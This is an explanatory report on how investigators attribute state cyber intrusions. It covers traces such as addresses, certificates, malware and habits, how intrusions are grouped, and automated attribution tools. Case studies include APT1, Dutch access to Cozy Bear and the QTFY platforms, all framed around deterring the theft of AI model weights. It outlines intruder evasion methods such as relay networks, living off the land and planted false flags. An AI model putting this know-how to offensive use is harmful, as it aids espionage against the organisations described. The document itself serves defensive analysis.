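# How quickly and how surely state cyber intrusions are attributed, and whether that would deter the theft of AI model weights

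## What does it mean to attribute an intrusion to a state?

Attribution is the work of finding out who is responsible for an intrusion, meaning an unauthorised entry into a computer or network. Governments intrude on the networks of other governments, companies and universities, mostly to spy and sometimes to sabotage. They seldom admit it, so investigators have to reason from the traces in the victim's machines and whatever else they can learn. *Cyber Threats to Elections*, a lexicon from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines attribution as "a determination of the perpetrators and/or sponsors of a cyber operation". Much of the difficulty is that an investigator may identify the perpetrator but never learn who the sponsor was, or whether there was one.

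### An invented intrusion

Suppose that an intelligence service wants the designs of a gas turbine made by a company in another country. On 3 March one of its officers emails a few junior employees a spreadsheet that looks like a hiring plan. (*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how an employee of the security firm RSA retrieved a message like this from a junk folder in 2011 and opened the attachment.) The officer's spreadsheet contains code that uses a flaw in the victim's software to install malware (malicious software). The infected machine then regularly contacts a computer the officer controls, called the command server, and runs whatever instructions come back. The officer connects to the command server only through a small relay network, made up of a rented machine in a third country and a hijacked home router in a fourth.

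Over the next few weeks the officer collects passwords, moves from the first employee's machine to the engineers' machines, and finds the drawings. The officer encrypts the files so the company's outgoing filters will not recognise them, then copies them to the command server in batches through the summer.

On 14 September a routine scan finds a program whose hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, matches a piece of known malware. The hash is an indicator, a trace that ties a machine to an intrusion. The command server's internet address and the domain name the officer registered for it are indicators too. Investigators also note that the intruder sent hiring-plan emails to junior staff, then connected remotely to computers at other desks, and always worked on weekdays. These habits are called tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. Intruders can replace a server far more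 easily than they can change how they work.

The company now knows that somebody broke in, roughly how, and which server received the drawings, but not who rented the server or who that person works for.

### Machine, person, responsible party

An attribution can identify a machine, the person at the keyboard, or the party ultimately responsible. People tend to conflate these when they ask who did it. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), Herbert Lin, a scholar of cyber policy at Stanford University, distinguishes them and uses a scenario of his own to show how much they can differ.

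Someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it. George has taken control of Karen's computer from Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian criminal gang. The head of the gang, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Ivan and Sergey had dinner two weeks before the attack. They did not talk about computers, but Ivan mentioned that something at a Defense Department site in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

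Investigators begin with Karen's internet address, which the attacked computer has recorded. Her internet provider may be able to identify the account that used it, if the provider kept its logs and several customers were not sharing the address. With a warrant, investigators can examine her computer, where they may find malware that contacts an address in Greece. If Karen lived in Brazil, they might first need the Brazilian government's permission. Each further machine in the chain raises the same technical and legal obstacles, and at any machine investigators may be unable to trace the intrusion further.

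Even if it does lead to the machine in Greece and to an account in George's name, someone else may have stolen his password. Lin compares this to a road death in which the police know whose car struck the pedestrian but not who was driving. Identifying the person requires evidence from outside the computers. In the scenario, an American agency that has infiltrated a Chinese discussion forum finds George asking, eight days before the attack, about security at the San Francisco site. The evidence against George still does not show whether he acted for himself, for the gang or for a government, and there may be no file on his computer that does.

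The victim's purpose determines which of these answers is useful. An administrator who sees his files disappearing needs to identify the machine so that he can block it, even though Karen is innocent. A prosecutor needs to identify George. A government that hopes to prevent the next attack needs to identify whoever hired George, because that party can hire someone else. Deterrence therefore depends on identifying that party, which is the attribution furthest removed from the technical evidence.

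Investigators do not always answer these questions in order. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report on a group of intruders that it called APT1. As Lin describes it, Mandiant was sure that it had distinguished several individual personas and much less sure of their real names, yet it tied the group with high confidence to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army by matching the group's mission, size and location to the unit's. Rid and Buchanan note that something similar can happen in conventional war, where a country that has been bombed can recognise the aircraft as Israeli without identifying the pilots. Network intruders carry no such markings, so the link to an organisation often comes from a single careless individual.

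Rid and Buchanan, then both at King's College London, divide the investigators' work into three levels, whereas Lin divides the answers they might reach. At the tactical level, analysts establish how the intruders got in and what their code did. At the operational level, they reconstruct the campaign and the profile of whoever ran it, and compare rival explanations. The strategic level concerns who is responsible, why they did it and how the victim should respond. They call the scheme the Q Model, chiefly because attribution consists of asking questions.

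Uncertainty tends to grow as attribution moves from technical questions to strategic ones. The logs may show precisely how the intruder entered, but the motive has to be inferred. A wider range of sources helps with this, while more forensic detail may not. In the late 1990s, investigators gave the name Moonlight Maze to a campaign in which intruders copied files from the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Military analysts even checked overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the campaign to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty. The need for such varied sources gives states an advantage over companies on strategic questions, because companies don't have satellites or spies.

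### When a hacker's act becomes a state's

Even when every fact about an intrusion is known, someone must still decide which state to hold responsible. Lin's readers know everything about George, yet they could still blame Greece, where he sat, China, whose citizen he is, or Russia, whose officer complained at dinner. Lin borrows a scale of state involvement from the cyber policy writer Jason Healey. At the lowest level, a state cannot even detect the hackers on its soil. At the next, it forbids hacking but cannot enforce the ban. At higher levels, it tolerates hacking, then encourages it, directs it and finally carries it out itself. The level at which a state becomes responsible is a question of policy and law that forensics cannot help answer.

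International law sets a high threshold for attributing an intrusion to a state. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules as a group of Chinese and European lawyers jointly read them. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as a military hacking unit, even when an officer exceeds orders. It is also responsible for private firms that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and for hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. On the majority view, "control" means control over the particular operation from beginning to end. A minority would accept a looser test for organised groups, under which a state would be responsible if it funded or trained the group and also helped with the planning. Paying hackers, sheltering them, supplying their tools or ignoring what they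 do does not by itself meet the prevailing standard.

The country an attack appears to come from is also weak evidence of which state is responsible, because an intruder can choose that country by using relay networks. A group of government experts at the United Nations agreed in 2015 that the launch of an operation from a state's territory or infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state, according to UNIDIR's *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible State behavior* (2019). The experts added that states should substantiate their accusations.

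Legal attribution may matter less for espionage than it seems. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from political attribution, a declaration of responsibility that need not meet any legal standard. They also note that a victim is entitled to take countermeasures only in response to a prior wrongful act. Lin observes that international law has traditionally placed no constraint on spying, so a government could prove who stole its secrets and still have no recognised legal wrong to respond to. Its response would then be largely a political choice.

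### Four dates

The invented intrusion has a calendar, and arguments about attribution often go astray by mixing up its entries.

| Date | What happens | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The intruder first gets in | 3 March |
| Detection | The victim, or someone else, notices | 14 September |
| Private attribution | Investigators conclude who is responsible and keep it to themselves | 2 December |
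| Public attribution | Someone names the responsible party openly | 10 February (a security company); 8 June (the victim's government) |

The dwell time is the time from entry to detection, here 195 days. The attribution lag is the time from detection to attribution, and it depends on which attribution is counted. The lag is 149 days to the company's statement and 267 days to the government's. The private attribution came after only 79 days, but outsiders rarely learn the date of a private attribution. Sometimes there is no public date, because a government can make a firm attribution without announcing it.

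The order is not fixed either. Rid and Buchanan note that an intelligence source may reveal an intrusion before any technical indicator does, and occasionally before the intrusion begins. A government then knows who is responsible before the victim knows about the intrusion.

Published statistics do not always measure these intervals separately. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which draws on a European database of cyber incidents, counts from the start of an incident to its public attribution, which combines dwell time and lag in one figure (344 days for the company's statement above). By this measure, most attributions come within four months, but some take 50 months or longer. The four-month figure is a poor guide to how quickly spies are identified, because the database also covers criminals and activists who claim their own attacks, often quickly. EuRepoC finds that official and legal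 attributions take longer.

### Who does the naming

Security companies produce most of the detailed public attributions. Victims invite them into their networks, and they can publish without exposing a government's secret sources. Lin cautions that a striking report has marketing value for the company, and that company reports don't go through the multi-agency review that government assessments normally do. Governments that tightly control their own companies may also assume that an American firm speaks for Washington.

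Officials sometimes name a state anonymously through the press, which makes the attribution public without committing the government to anything. Hints can work similarly. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and mentioned Iran's ambitions in cyberspace a few paragraphs later. Much of the press took this as an accusation, although Rid and Buchanan point out that he had not stated a link between the two.

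An official attribution is one that a government makes in its own name. It carries diplomatic weight that a company's report lacks, but it often includes less evidence. When the United States formally accused Russia on 7 October 2016 of hacking the Democratic National Committee, the statement offered no evidence for its assessment, as Banks notes in *State Responsibility & Attribution of Cyber Intrusions* (2017).

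Criminal charges usually give more detail. In May 2014 US prosecutors indicted five officers of Unit 61398, listing six victim organisations and when the officers took sensitive files. Rid and Buchanan still judge the indictment less forensically detailed than the report Mandiant had published on the same unit 15 months earlier. An indictment is also still the government's accusation. A court makes its own attribution only when it rules on the evidence, which generally requires a defendant to stand trial.

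### Model weights, and a thief's expectations

A model's weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, calls them the crown jewels of an AI developer because they embody the computing power, data and research that went into training. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. A thief avoids that expense and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its basic structure, which the weights may reveal. The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring, which would appeal to a state that wants a model for hacking or weapons research. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its day, fill terabytes but can still be copied.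 The know-how behind them is harder to steal whole because it is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains. Weight theft also differs from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another's outputs without obtaining the weights. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, in a warning covered by eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

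Security measures alone may not keep a determined state out. Citing the *Financial Times*, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that security reviews place the two companies at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's scale. A developer at that level can stop criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop hackers who work for a government. If such hackers can get in, some of the protection would have to come from their government's reluctance to send them.

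Lin thinks such reluctance is possible, because even a skilled intruder can never be certain of staying anonymous. Rid and Buchanan warn that states may stop fearing exposure if it has few consequences. Both points concern what may be called attribution risk, the harm an attacker expects from being identified, weighted by how likely identification is. Would a government that wanted to steal a frontier model's weights expect identification quick and certain enough to deter it?

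## What evidence do intruders leave, and how is it grouped?

Whether investigators can identify a thief depends first on what the thief leaves behind. An intrusion usually leaves several kinds of traces. For each one, investigators should ask whether another group could have bought, rented or downloaded the same thing, and whether the intruder could have planted it. They then compare the traces with those from earlier incidents and group incidents that look like one actor's work into an intrusion set, which they can do without any idea who the actor is.

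### Addresses, domains and certificates

An internet address shows which connection a device was using at a particular moment. Anyone can look up which network holds the address and roughly where it is. Saha, Mattei and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners for *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, and 12 of them relied on addresses, domains and command servers when they tried to name a country. Some of them also complained that this evidence had become unreliable. An intruder can rent a cloud server in almost any country and give it up the next day, and the address then passes to someone else.

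Domain registrations can reveal more, because whoever registers a domain has to supply contact details. The details may be false, but a false email address used to register ten domains still links them. Others can forge such a link once a security report has published the address.

An encryption certificate is a small file that a server presents so that other machines can exchange encrypted traffic with it. Intruders often generate their own, and a program that generates many may fill in the fields the same way each time. Anyone can scan the internet and collect certificates, so investigators who know of one server can look for others with matching certificates. The malware behind LapDogs, a network of more than 1,000 hijacked devices that serves China-linked intruders, generates certificates on the machines it infects, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese "LapDogs" ORB Network Targets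 US and Asia*. An imitator can copy the visible fields of a certificate but not the secret key that belongs to it. A shared key is therefore much better evidence than a shared name that two servers have the same operator, unless the key came with a tool that many people own.

### Malware

Analysts usually begin by searching for a file's hash in public databases and running the file on an isolated machine to see what it does. Changing a single character alters the hash, so they also compute looser fingerprints that tend to survive small changes, such as one based on the list of system functions the program calls. A specialist may then take the program apart and look for quirks of coding style that also appear in older samples.

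Shared code is weaker evidence than it seems, because programmers copy from each other. In February 2018 Talos, Cisco's threat research group, examined the malware that had disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Another company had found that 18.5% of the malware's code matched a password-stealing tool of APT3, a group usually linked to China. But that tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. The Olympics malware also wiped large files in the same unusual way as a North Korean group's malware, though whoever wrote it could have copied the method, which a security company had already published.

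Some malware circulates only among groups from one country. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) mentions two programs, ShadowPad and 8.t, that Chinese groups reportedly share privately. A practitioner in the interview study described one company that developed malware for about ten Chinese groups. An investigator can't tell from such a program which group broke in, but it may be enough for a government that only wants to know which country to blame.

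Programs also usually carry a timestamp, added automatically when they are built, and may record the language setting of the programmer's computer. Timestamps from dozens of samples can reveal the programmer's working hours, but they are among the easiest traces to fake, since an intruder can overwrite them in seconds. IT Security Guru's *Threat actors master 'False Flags' tactics to deceive victims and security teams* (2018) reports that researchers at the security company Kaspersky collected cases in which intruders had planted timestamps, phrases in a foreign language and other groups' malware. The makers of the Olympic malware forged the Rich header, a less familiar record of the programmer's tools.

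### Habits and victims

The times when an intruder types commands are harder to falsify than a build time, because the victim's machines record them. One practitioner recalled North Korean intruders who worked from nine to nine, six days a week. Such a pattern is better for ruling out countries than for identifying one, since Moscow, Baghdad and Nairobi all keep the same time. An intruder who wants to mislead has to work nights for months or schedule the commands in advance. An intrusion run by AI agents may not keep regular hours.

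Many analysts regard TTPs as the best evidence, because habits are hard to change. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero tested this belief on two public catalogues. ATT&CK, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, covered 152 groups and 839 techniques. Malpedia covered 800 groups, most of them in less depth. Only 52 of the ATT&CK groups, or 34%, had a technique that no other group in the catalogue used. Software was more distinctive in ATT&CK, where 73% of groups had a program of their own, but only 24% did in the larger Malpedia collection. The researchers then merged the catalogues and added vulnerabilities and further techniques extracted from thousands of security reports, but 64% of the 807 groups still had no behaviour specific to them.

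That figure partly reflects missing records. The researchers had no recorded behaviour for 389 of the 807 groups, and about 70% of the other 418 had at least one behaviour not recorded for any other group. But missing records also make common behaviours look unique. APT28, a Russian group, is the only one that ATT&CK associates with flooding a network with traffic, which is a very common kind of attack. A combination of ordinary habits might still identify a group. On average, two ATT&CK groups share only 7% of the techniques they use between them, but incomplete records would lower that number too.

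In the invented theft of turbine designs, the officer got in with a malicious attachment to a targeted email. Of the 152 groups in ATT&CK, 72 use the same technique, so the finding alone is nearly useless for attribution. Ransomware specialists interviewed for *High Stakes, Low Certainty* (van der Horst, Kho and colleagues, 2025) similarly found TTPs too generic and relied more often on addresses and other simple indicators.

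An intruder's choice of victims is hard to fake because it follows from what he wants. A spy who breaks into shipyards only to resemble another country's spies has to work on networks that are of no use to him. Analysts must first establish that the intruder chose the victim specifically. One practitioner's email filter shows which other customers received the same message, and if a thousand did, the intruder wasn't targeting this company in particular. The main weakness of this evidence is that several states may want the same technology, such as a turbine.

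### Joining three incidents

Suppose investigators compare the turbine theft with two more invented intrusions, one at a university's engineering department and one at a shipyard. They find five traces that each appear in at least two of the three intrusions.

| Shared trace | Turbine maker | University | Shipyard | Value as a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimikatz | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Address of a rented relay machine | Yes | No | Yes | None |
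| A backdoor not seen elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No | High |
| Certificates with the same misspelt company name | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Email address that registered the domains | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |

The turbine maker shares four traces with the university and two with the shipyard, but the two shared with the shipyard are weak evidence of a common intruder. One is Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a computer's memory and which Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero found in the records of 46 groups. The other is a relay machine belonging to a contractor that passes traffic for several groups. Nothing else connects the shipyard to the other two incidents, though a simple count of shared traces would make all three look related.

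The intrusions at the turbine maker and the university still share the backdoor, the misspelling and the email address. The backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access, is the strongest evidence because nobody has published its code. Anyone could have copied the misspelling or the email address, but it is hard to see why someone would have copied both and also obtained the backdoor. Two separate groups could also have bought all three from the same supplier, so investigators would check whether the intruders behaved alike, for example by sending hiring plans to junior staff and working the same hours. If they did, the two intrusions form a small intrusion set.

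Many analysts organise such comparisons with the Diamond Model. For each incident they record the adversary's capabilities, infrastructure and victim, and then look for overlaps with other incidents. The model also has a field for the adversary, which they leave blank at this stage because identifying the government, unit or person responsible is a separate problem.

Another company might group the intrusions differently. Suppose the shipyard hires a firm that has seen the turbine maker's connection logs but not the malware, and that doesn't know how many groups use the relay machine. This firm puts the intrusions at the turbine maker and the shipyard in one set and names it. Meanwhile, the first company has named a set made up of the intrusions at the turbine maker and the university. A reader who notices the turbine maker in both sets may think the two names refer to the same actor and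 attribute all three intrusions to it.

Real names cause this sort of trouble constantly, and 13 of the 15 practitioners complained about it. APT28 is also called Fancy Bear, for example, and APT36 is also called Transparent Tribe. One practitioner blamed companies that publish without checking what others have found. But even careful companies would disagree, because each sees mainly its own customers' networks and decides for itself how much overlap justifies a merger. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero combined their two catalogues by merging entries that shared a name or alias, and they acknowledge that some matches may be wrong. The catalogues also rest on largely different evidence, since only 522 of about 16,000 links to security reports appear in both.

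Some companies group incidents without trying to identify the actor. Sophos' *Enough attribution to count* recommends grouping related incidents into "Threat Activity Clusters", which help defenders recognise the next incident whoever is behind it. One practitioner told Saha, Mattei and colleagues that clients mostly want to know the intruders are gone, and that naming a country comes "right at the end, if at all". Some intrusions probably remain unattributed because nobody paid for an attribution.

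### Intruders who leave less behind

Relay networks make IP addresses even weaker evidence. In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with agencies from nine other countries, published *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*, a warning about networks made up mostly of hijacked home and office routers. It describes a typical intruder who enters such a network through one machine, passes through several hijacked devices and leaves from one in the victim's region. In the victim's logs, the connection then appears to come from a local broadband customer. The NCSC believes that most China-linked groups now work this way and that several groups may use the same network. Some networks also carry legitimate customers' traffic.

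The devices change constantly as owners replace or update them and the operators hijack new ones. Computer Weekly reported that the security company Mandiant found in 2024 that an address could leave such a network after as little as 31 days. By the time one victim has published an address, the intruder may have stopped using it, and a second victim who finds it in old logs can't be sure that the same group was using it then. Mandiant called this problem "IOC extinction", where IOC stands for "indicator of compromise". Mixed networks make it even harder to link an address to one group. MITRE ATT&CK's *FLORAHOX Activity* describes a network that combines discontinued router models with rented commercial servers and has carried the traffic of several groups.

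Whoever runs these networks also leaves traces. A network called Raptor Train, which infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024, belonged to a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group. The FBI also held the company responsible for intrusions that investigators had attributed to a group called Flax Typhoon. The NCSC now advises organisations at the highest risk to track each relay network as if it were a group of intruders, and to map it using its machines' certificates and greeting messages. This may identify a contractor in a particular country even if the customer who broke in remains unknown.

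Intruders avoid leaving a different part of the evidence when they use stolen credentials and a system's own tools. An intruder who logs in with an employee's password needs no malware, and can then use programs that administrators use every day, such as PowerShell, which comes with Windows. Practitioners call this "living off the land", and one said that some of the bigger groups had moved strongly away from using their own programs. The investigator then has no unusual file to compare with older ones, and the commands may match those of dozens of groups. Software can list the commands, but a person still has to judge whether the employee or an intruder typed them.

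In such a case, the surviving evidence is mainly the time and source of each login, the order of the commands, and the files the intruder opened. Even these traces may come from more than one actor. Practitioners described groups that appeared to have taken over another group's servers, and state intruders who sold their methods to criminals once they had finished.

### Automated attribution

In *AURA*, Rani and Shukla (2025) built a system in which a language model searches 2,199 security reports for passages that resemble a new case and then names a group. They tested it on 30 later reports, which GPT-4o had first reduced to lists of techniques, indicators, malware names and dates. With three attempts allowed, the best model named the right group in 63% of cases and the right country in 87%. With only 30 cases, the 63% figure could easily be 17 points too high or too low. The models date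 from 2024, and current ones might do considerably better.

The system sometimes confused groups from the same country. It mistook APT28 for APT29, which are both Russian, and the Lazarus Group for Kimsuky, which are both North Korean. As with malware that groups share privately, the country was easier to recognise than the group.

Rani and Shukla's test left out the hardest part of an investigation, which is finding the evidence and deciding what belongs to the same intrusion. In one case they describe in detail, the list included a program called Crimson RAT, and the system attributed the intrusion to APT36 partly because that group is known to use it. An analyst had already found and recognised the program and linked it to the intrusion. The same objection applies to *Cyber Threat Hunting* (Kanwal, Noor and colleagues, 2025), which reports 95% accuracy for software that attributes written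 reports by the attack patterns in their text. Earlier systems in its review scored between 86.5% and 95%, but had only 10, 12 or 36 groups to choose from.

In *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) used malware samples instead of reports to test how a classifier performs when the group responsible is missing from its training data. They first trained an ordinary classifier on samples from 12 groups. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 91%. They then removed one group at a time from the training data but kept its samples in the test, so the classifier had to assign them to one of the remaining groups. Precision fell to 78% on average, and to 54% when the missing group was Gorgon Group, which MITRE suspects is based in Pakistan. The classifier attributed many of that group's samples to two Russian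 groups, APT28 and APT29.

Their own method has a separate classifier for each group, applies the most reliable first, and names no group unless one of them is sufficiently confident. In the hardest test, it had classifiers for 12 groups and was given samples from those and 60 others. It named no group for 94% of the samples from the 60 unfamiliar groups, and its precision was 92%. However, the confidence requirement also left 30% of the samples from the 12 known groups unattributed.

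The method wrongly names a group for 6% of samples from unfamiliar groups, which matters more when such samples are common. If they made up 870 of every 1,000 samples, the method would, at the rates above, attach a wrong name to about 52 of them. It would name a group for about 91 of the other 130, so more than a third of its attributions would be wrong. Williams and colleagues state that 87% of their test samples came from unfamiliar groups, but that is hard to reconcile with 92% precision. Their results fit much better if there were 87 samples from unfamiliar groups for every 100 from known groups.

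Someone investigating a new intrusion does not know how likely it is that an unfamiliar group is responsible, and has none of the labels on which these scores depend. In the tests, an answer counts as right if it agrees with whoever labelled the sample or wrote the report, so a system trained on a mistaken attribution will repeat it and score well. Williams and colleagues also drew their main training and test samples from the same collection, so close variants of one program could appear in both. A new campaign may resemble nothing in the collection, or may contain traces that the intruder planted. A malware classifier cannot help if the intruder used only stolen passwords and the victim's own tools.

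## How is a group of intrusions tied to a government, a unit or a person?

An intrusion set may cover hundreds of break-ins without naming any of the intruders. To learn whom they work for, investigators usually need a record that connects their tools to a particular person or organization, such as a phone number, a bank card or a photograph, and the victim's computers rarely hold one.

In the invented set of intrusions at the turbine maker and the university, the domains used in both were registered with the same email address, so investigators would probably start there. To open the account, the officer may have had to give a phone number, or a second address for recovering a lost password. If he once used that second address to sell a car, they may be able to find his name. One such lapse can be enough to identify him, even if he otherwise kept his work and private accounts apart for years.

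### Evidence from outside the victim's network

A security company can look for such lapses in public forums, domain registrations and the malware itself, but it can't make an email provider open a mailbox. Police can do that if a court agrees. They can also seize a command server, whose logs may show where the operator connected from and whose disks may hold files from victims who hadn't noticed the intrusion. Sometimes they can get access to the victims' machines too. In the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant, an FBI agent asks a court in Pennsylvania for access to computers across the United States that are infected with a malicious program called PlugX.

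Other records become public because somebody leaks them or carelessly leaves them online. Documents from a contractor or supplier are especially useful because they may name the customer. Company registers show who owns a firm and when it was founded, and bank records show who pays it. Intelligence services can also intercept the attackers' communications or break into their computers.

All of these records can mislead. An account may be in a stolen name, a leaked document may be forged, and a registered owner may be a front. Outsiders can seldom check an intercept. Investigators therefore look for different kinds of records that agree.

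### APT1 and the building on Datong Road

In January 2010 Mandiant wrote that the Chinese government might be authorising the intrusions Mandiant was investigating, but that "there's no way to determine the extent of its involvement". Mandiant had changed its mind by 2013, when it published *APT1*, a report on the group of that name. The report uses only unclassified evidence, including what Mandiant had seen of the group's intrusions at 141 organisations since 2006.

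Mandiant first had to connect the group to a place. APT1's operators controlled their servers through Remote Desktop, a Windows program that shows one computer's screen on another. Between January 2011 and January 2013, Mandiant confirmed 1,905 of these logins from 832 internet addresses, of which 817 were in China. In 1,849 of them the keyboard was set to Simplified Chinese, a setting Remote Desktop picks up automatically from the operator's own computer. A tool that relayed the group's traffic exposed 614 addresses, and all but one belonged to four large networks in Shanghai, two of which serve the Pudong district. To leave the same traces, intruders from elsewhere would have had to work through hijacked machines in Shanghai almost without exception for two years and also set their own computers to Chinese.

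Pudong has millions of inhabitants, so the addresses alone could not identify an organisation. Mandiant therefore gathered information about one candidate in the district, Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. The Project 2049 Institute, a research group, had reported in 2011 that the unit appeared to be the army's main one for spying on the United States and Canada. Engineers who named the unit as their affiliation had published papers on covert communications and network security, and its recruitment requirements included English. Mandiant estimated that the unit's 12-storey building on Datong Road, finished in 2007, has room for about 2,000 people.

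"Unit 61398" is a cover number. Mandiant searched Chinese government websites and found no page that linked it to the unit's formal name, but it found the link in an internal memo from the state-owned company China Telecom, which was available online. The writer recommends letting the army run fibre-optic cable through the company's channels at the army's suggested price, because the work concerns national defence. After the unit's number, the memo gives its formal name in brackets as the 2nd Bureau of the General Staff's 3rd Department, which handles signals intelligence.

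Mandiant connected the intruders to the unit less directly, through similarities of mission, size and location rather than by tracing a login to the building. Some of these similarities are weaker evidence than they seem. Mandiant estimated that APT1 had dozens or possibly hundreds of operators and that the unit had hundreds or possibly thousands of staff, but those ranges would fit many organisations. It also noted that 87% of the victims had their headquarters in countries where English is the native language, but an American security company would see mostly American victims anyway. The location is better evidence, because few organisations in one district of Shanghai could run more than 1,000 attack servers. Mandiant conceded, with some irony, that a second secret organisation with a similar mission might be working just outside the unit's gates.

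The report also described three of the operators. One, who called himself UglyGorilla, registered domains for the group and wrote some of its malware. In January 2004 he had publicly shown an interest in China's "cyber troops". Another, DOTA, gave a Shanghai phone number when opening email accounts for the group. A third, SuperHard, disclosed that he was in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. These lapses link individuals to the group and to Shanghai, but they don't show who employed them.

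If Mandiant correctly identified the army unit behind the intrusions, it did not need to find an order from Beijing, because a state is responsible for its own army. The accusation is much weaker if Mandiant was right only that the group worked from the Pudong district. Dark Reading's *Chinese Military Tied To Major Cyberespionage Operation* quotes Mandiant's judgement that it was "highly unlikely that the Chinese Government is unaware" of a group working there. That could also be true of a criminal group, and it accuses the government only of knowing. The US indictment of five of the unit's officers in May 2014 supported the claim that the unit was responsible, and it came from investigators with powers that Mandiant lacked.

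### A camera in Moscow

The Dutch intelligence service AIVD reportedly reached the intruders before it learned about their victims. According to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, its hackers entered the network of a university building next to Red Square in the summer of 2014. The group they were watching turned out to be Cozy Bear, also called APT29, which Western services and security companies had been hunting for years.

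The Dutch were inside the network and could follow the operators as they worked. In November 2014 the operators used stolen passwords to enter the unclassified part of the US State Department's network. The AIVD and its military counterpart alerted the NSA's representative in The Hague and told the Americans which command servers the operators were using. The defenders cut off one server after another for 24 hours while the operators kept trying to reconnect. The Dutch later saw the same group break into the Democratic Party's systems.

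This access connected the intrusions to a particular room without any inference from shared code or addresses. It did not show who employed the people in the room, since a university building could also house students or a private contractor. To find out, the AIVD got into a security camera in the corridor, took a picture of everyone who entered, and compared the pictures with those of known Russian spies. It concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, led the group.

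One American source told the newspaper that in late 2015 NSA hackers broke into the phones of several senior Russian intelligence officers, and learned that the Russians would search the internet for news of an attack just before it happened. The Americans regarded this as indirect proof that the government was involved. Whoever made the searches presumably knew that an attack was coming, but may not have ordered it.

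If the account is accurate, this is about as strong as attribution gets, but the account rests on six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD declined to respond to the newspaper's findings, and AP reported that the Dutch interior minister would not address them. The Kremlin has denied all accusations of government involvement (The Moscow Times, 2018). The access also covered only one group. In July 2018 US prosecutors charged officers of another Russian service, the GRU, with stealing and leaking Democratic emails, so even complete access to Cozy Bear would not have shown who leaked them.

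Investigators can't count on such access, since a new firewall can end it. De Volkskrant calls the Dutch success something of a fluke and says the access lasted between 1 and 2.5 years.

### QTFY and its customers

The US Justice Department (2026) announced on 26 August that it had seized web domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searches the internet for vulnerable devices and infects them, and QTRouter uses the infected devices as a relay network. The department said a state-sponsored group called QTFY had created and run both platforms, and that its members work for the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company. The evidence is in an FBI affidavit, which the news site The Bureau describes in detail.

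The investigation began with two failed attacks in August 2019. Intruders tried to exploit a flaw in a device that protected a NASA server, but NASA had already installed the patch. The attempts still revealed an internet address. Subscriber records showed that somebody had leased it through an account that was in the name of a man in Changsha and linked to two Gmail addresses.

The FBI then served search warrants on Google in November 2020 and January 2021, and found five connected accounts. Some shared recovery addresses, and Google's tracking cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, showed that one user was opening several of them. This evidence linked the accounts to each other, even if the names on them were false.

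The mailboxes also contained years of complaints from organisations that the group had attacked through leased servers, and these complaints connected the intruders' accounts to other attacks. A medical centre in Ohio reported an attempt to use the same flaw as in the NASA case, and a financial group in Michigan listed eight addresses used against it in four weeks.

The FBI later connected this activity to the platforms. In September 2024 the group used a previously unknown flaw to enter the National Institutes of Health, three Department of Energy national laboratories and other organizations. Investigators traced the access to one internet address, and a month later one of the now-seized domains pointed to the same address. An address can pass to a different user within a month, so this would be weak evidence by itself.

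Payments for the domains gave investigators firmer evidence. In February 2022 an account that QTFY controlled paid $85.70 through PayPal to register one of them with a company in Phoenix. The payment was made from an internet address in Jiangsu, the province whose capital is Nanjing, with an Agricultural Bank of China debit card. In November somebody paid $43.83 for a second domain from an internet address in Taiwan, but the payment records listed a Chinese name, phone number and card. The payments also gave prosecutors legal grounds to seize the domains, because US law lets the government take property bought with international transfers that promote certain crimes.

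The affidavit also says that China's Ministry of State Security paid the company, which indicates that it hacked on Beijing's behalf. Some of QTFY's hackers were former soldiers who used their army contacts to win contracts. The Bureau does not give the dates, amounts or purposes of the ministry's payments, or explain how the FBI connected the man in Changsha to the company in Nanjing. *China-Linked Hacking Group Targets Critical Infrastructure* (gHale, 2026) summarises a joint advisory from the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, which more cautiously describes the company as having "business relationships" with units of the ministry.

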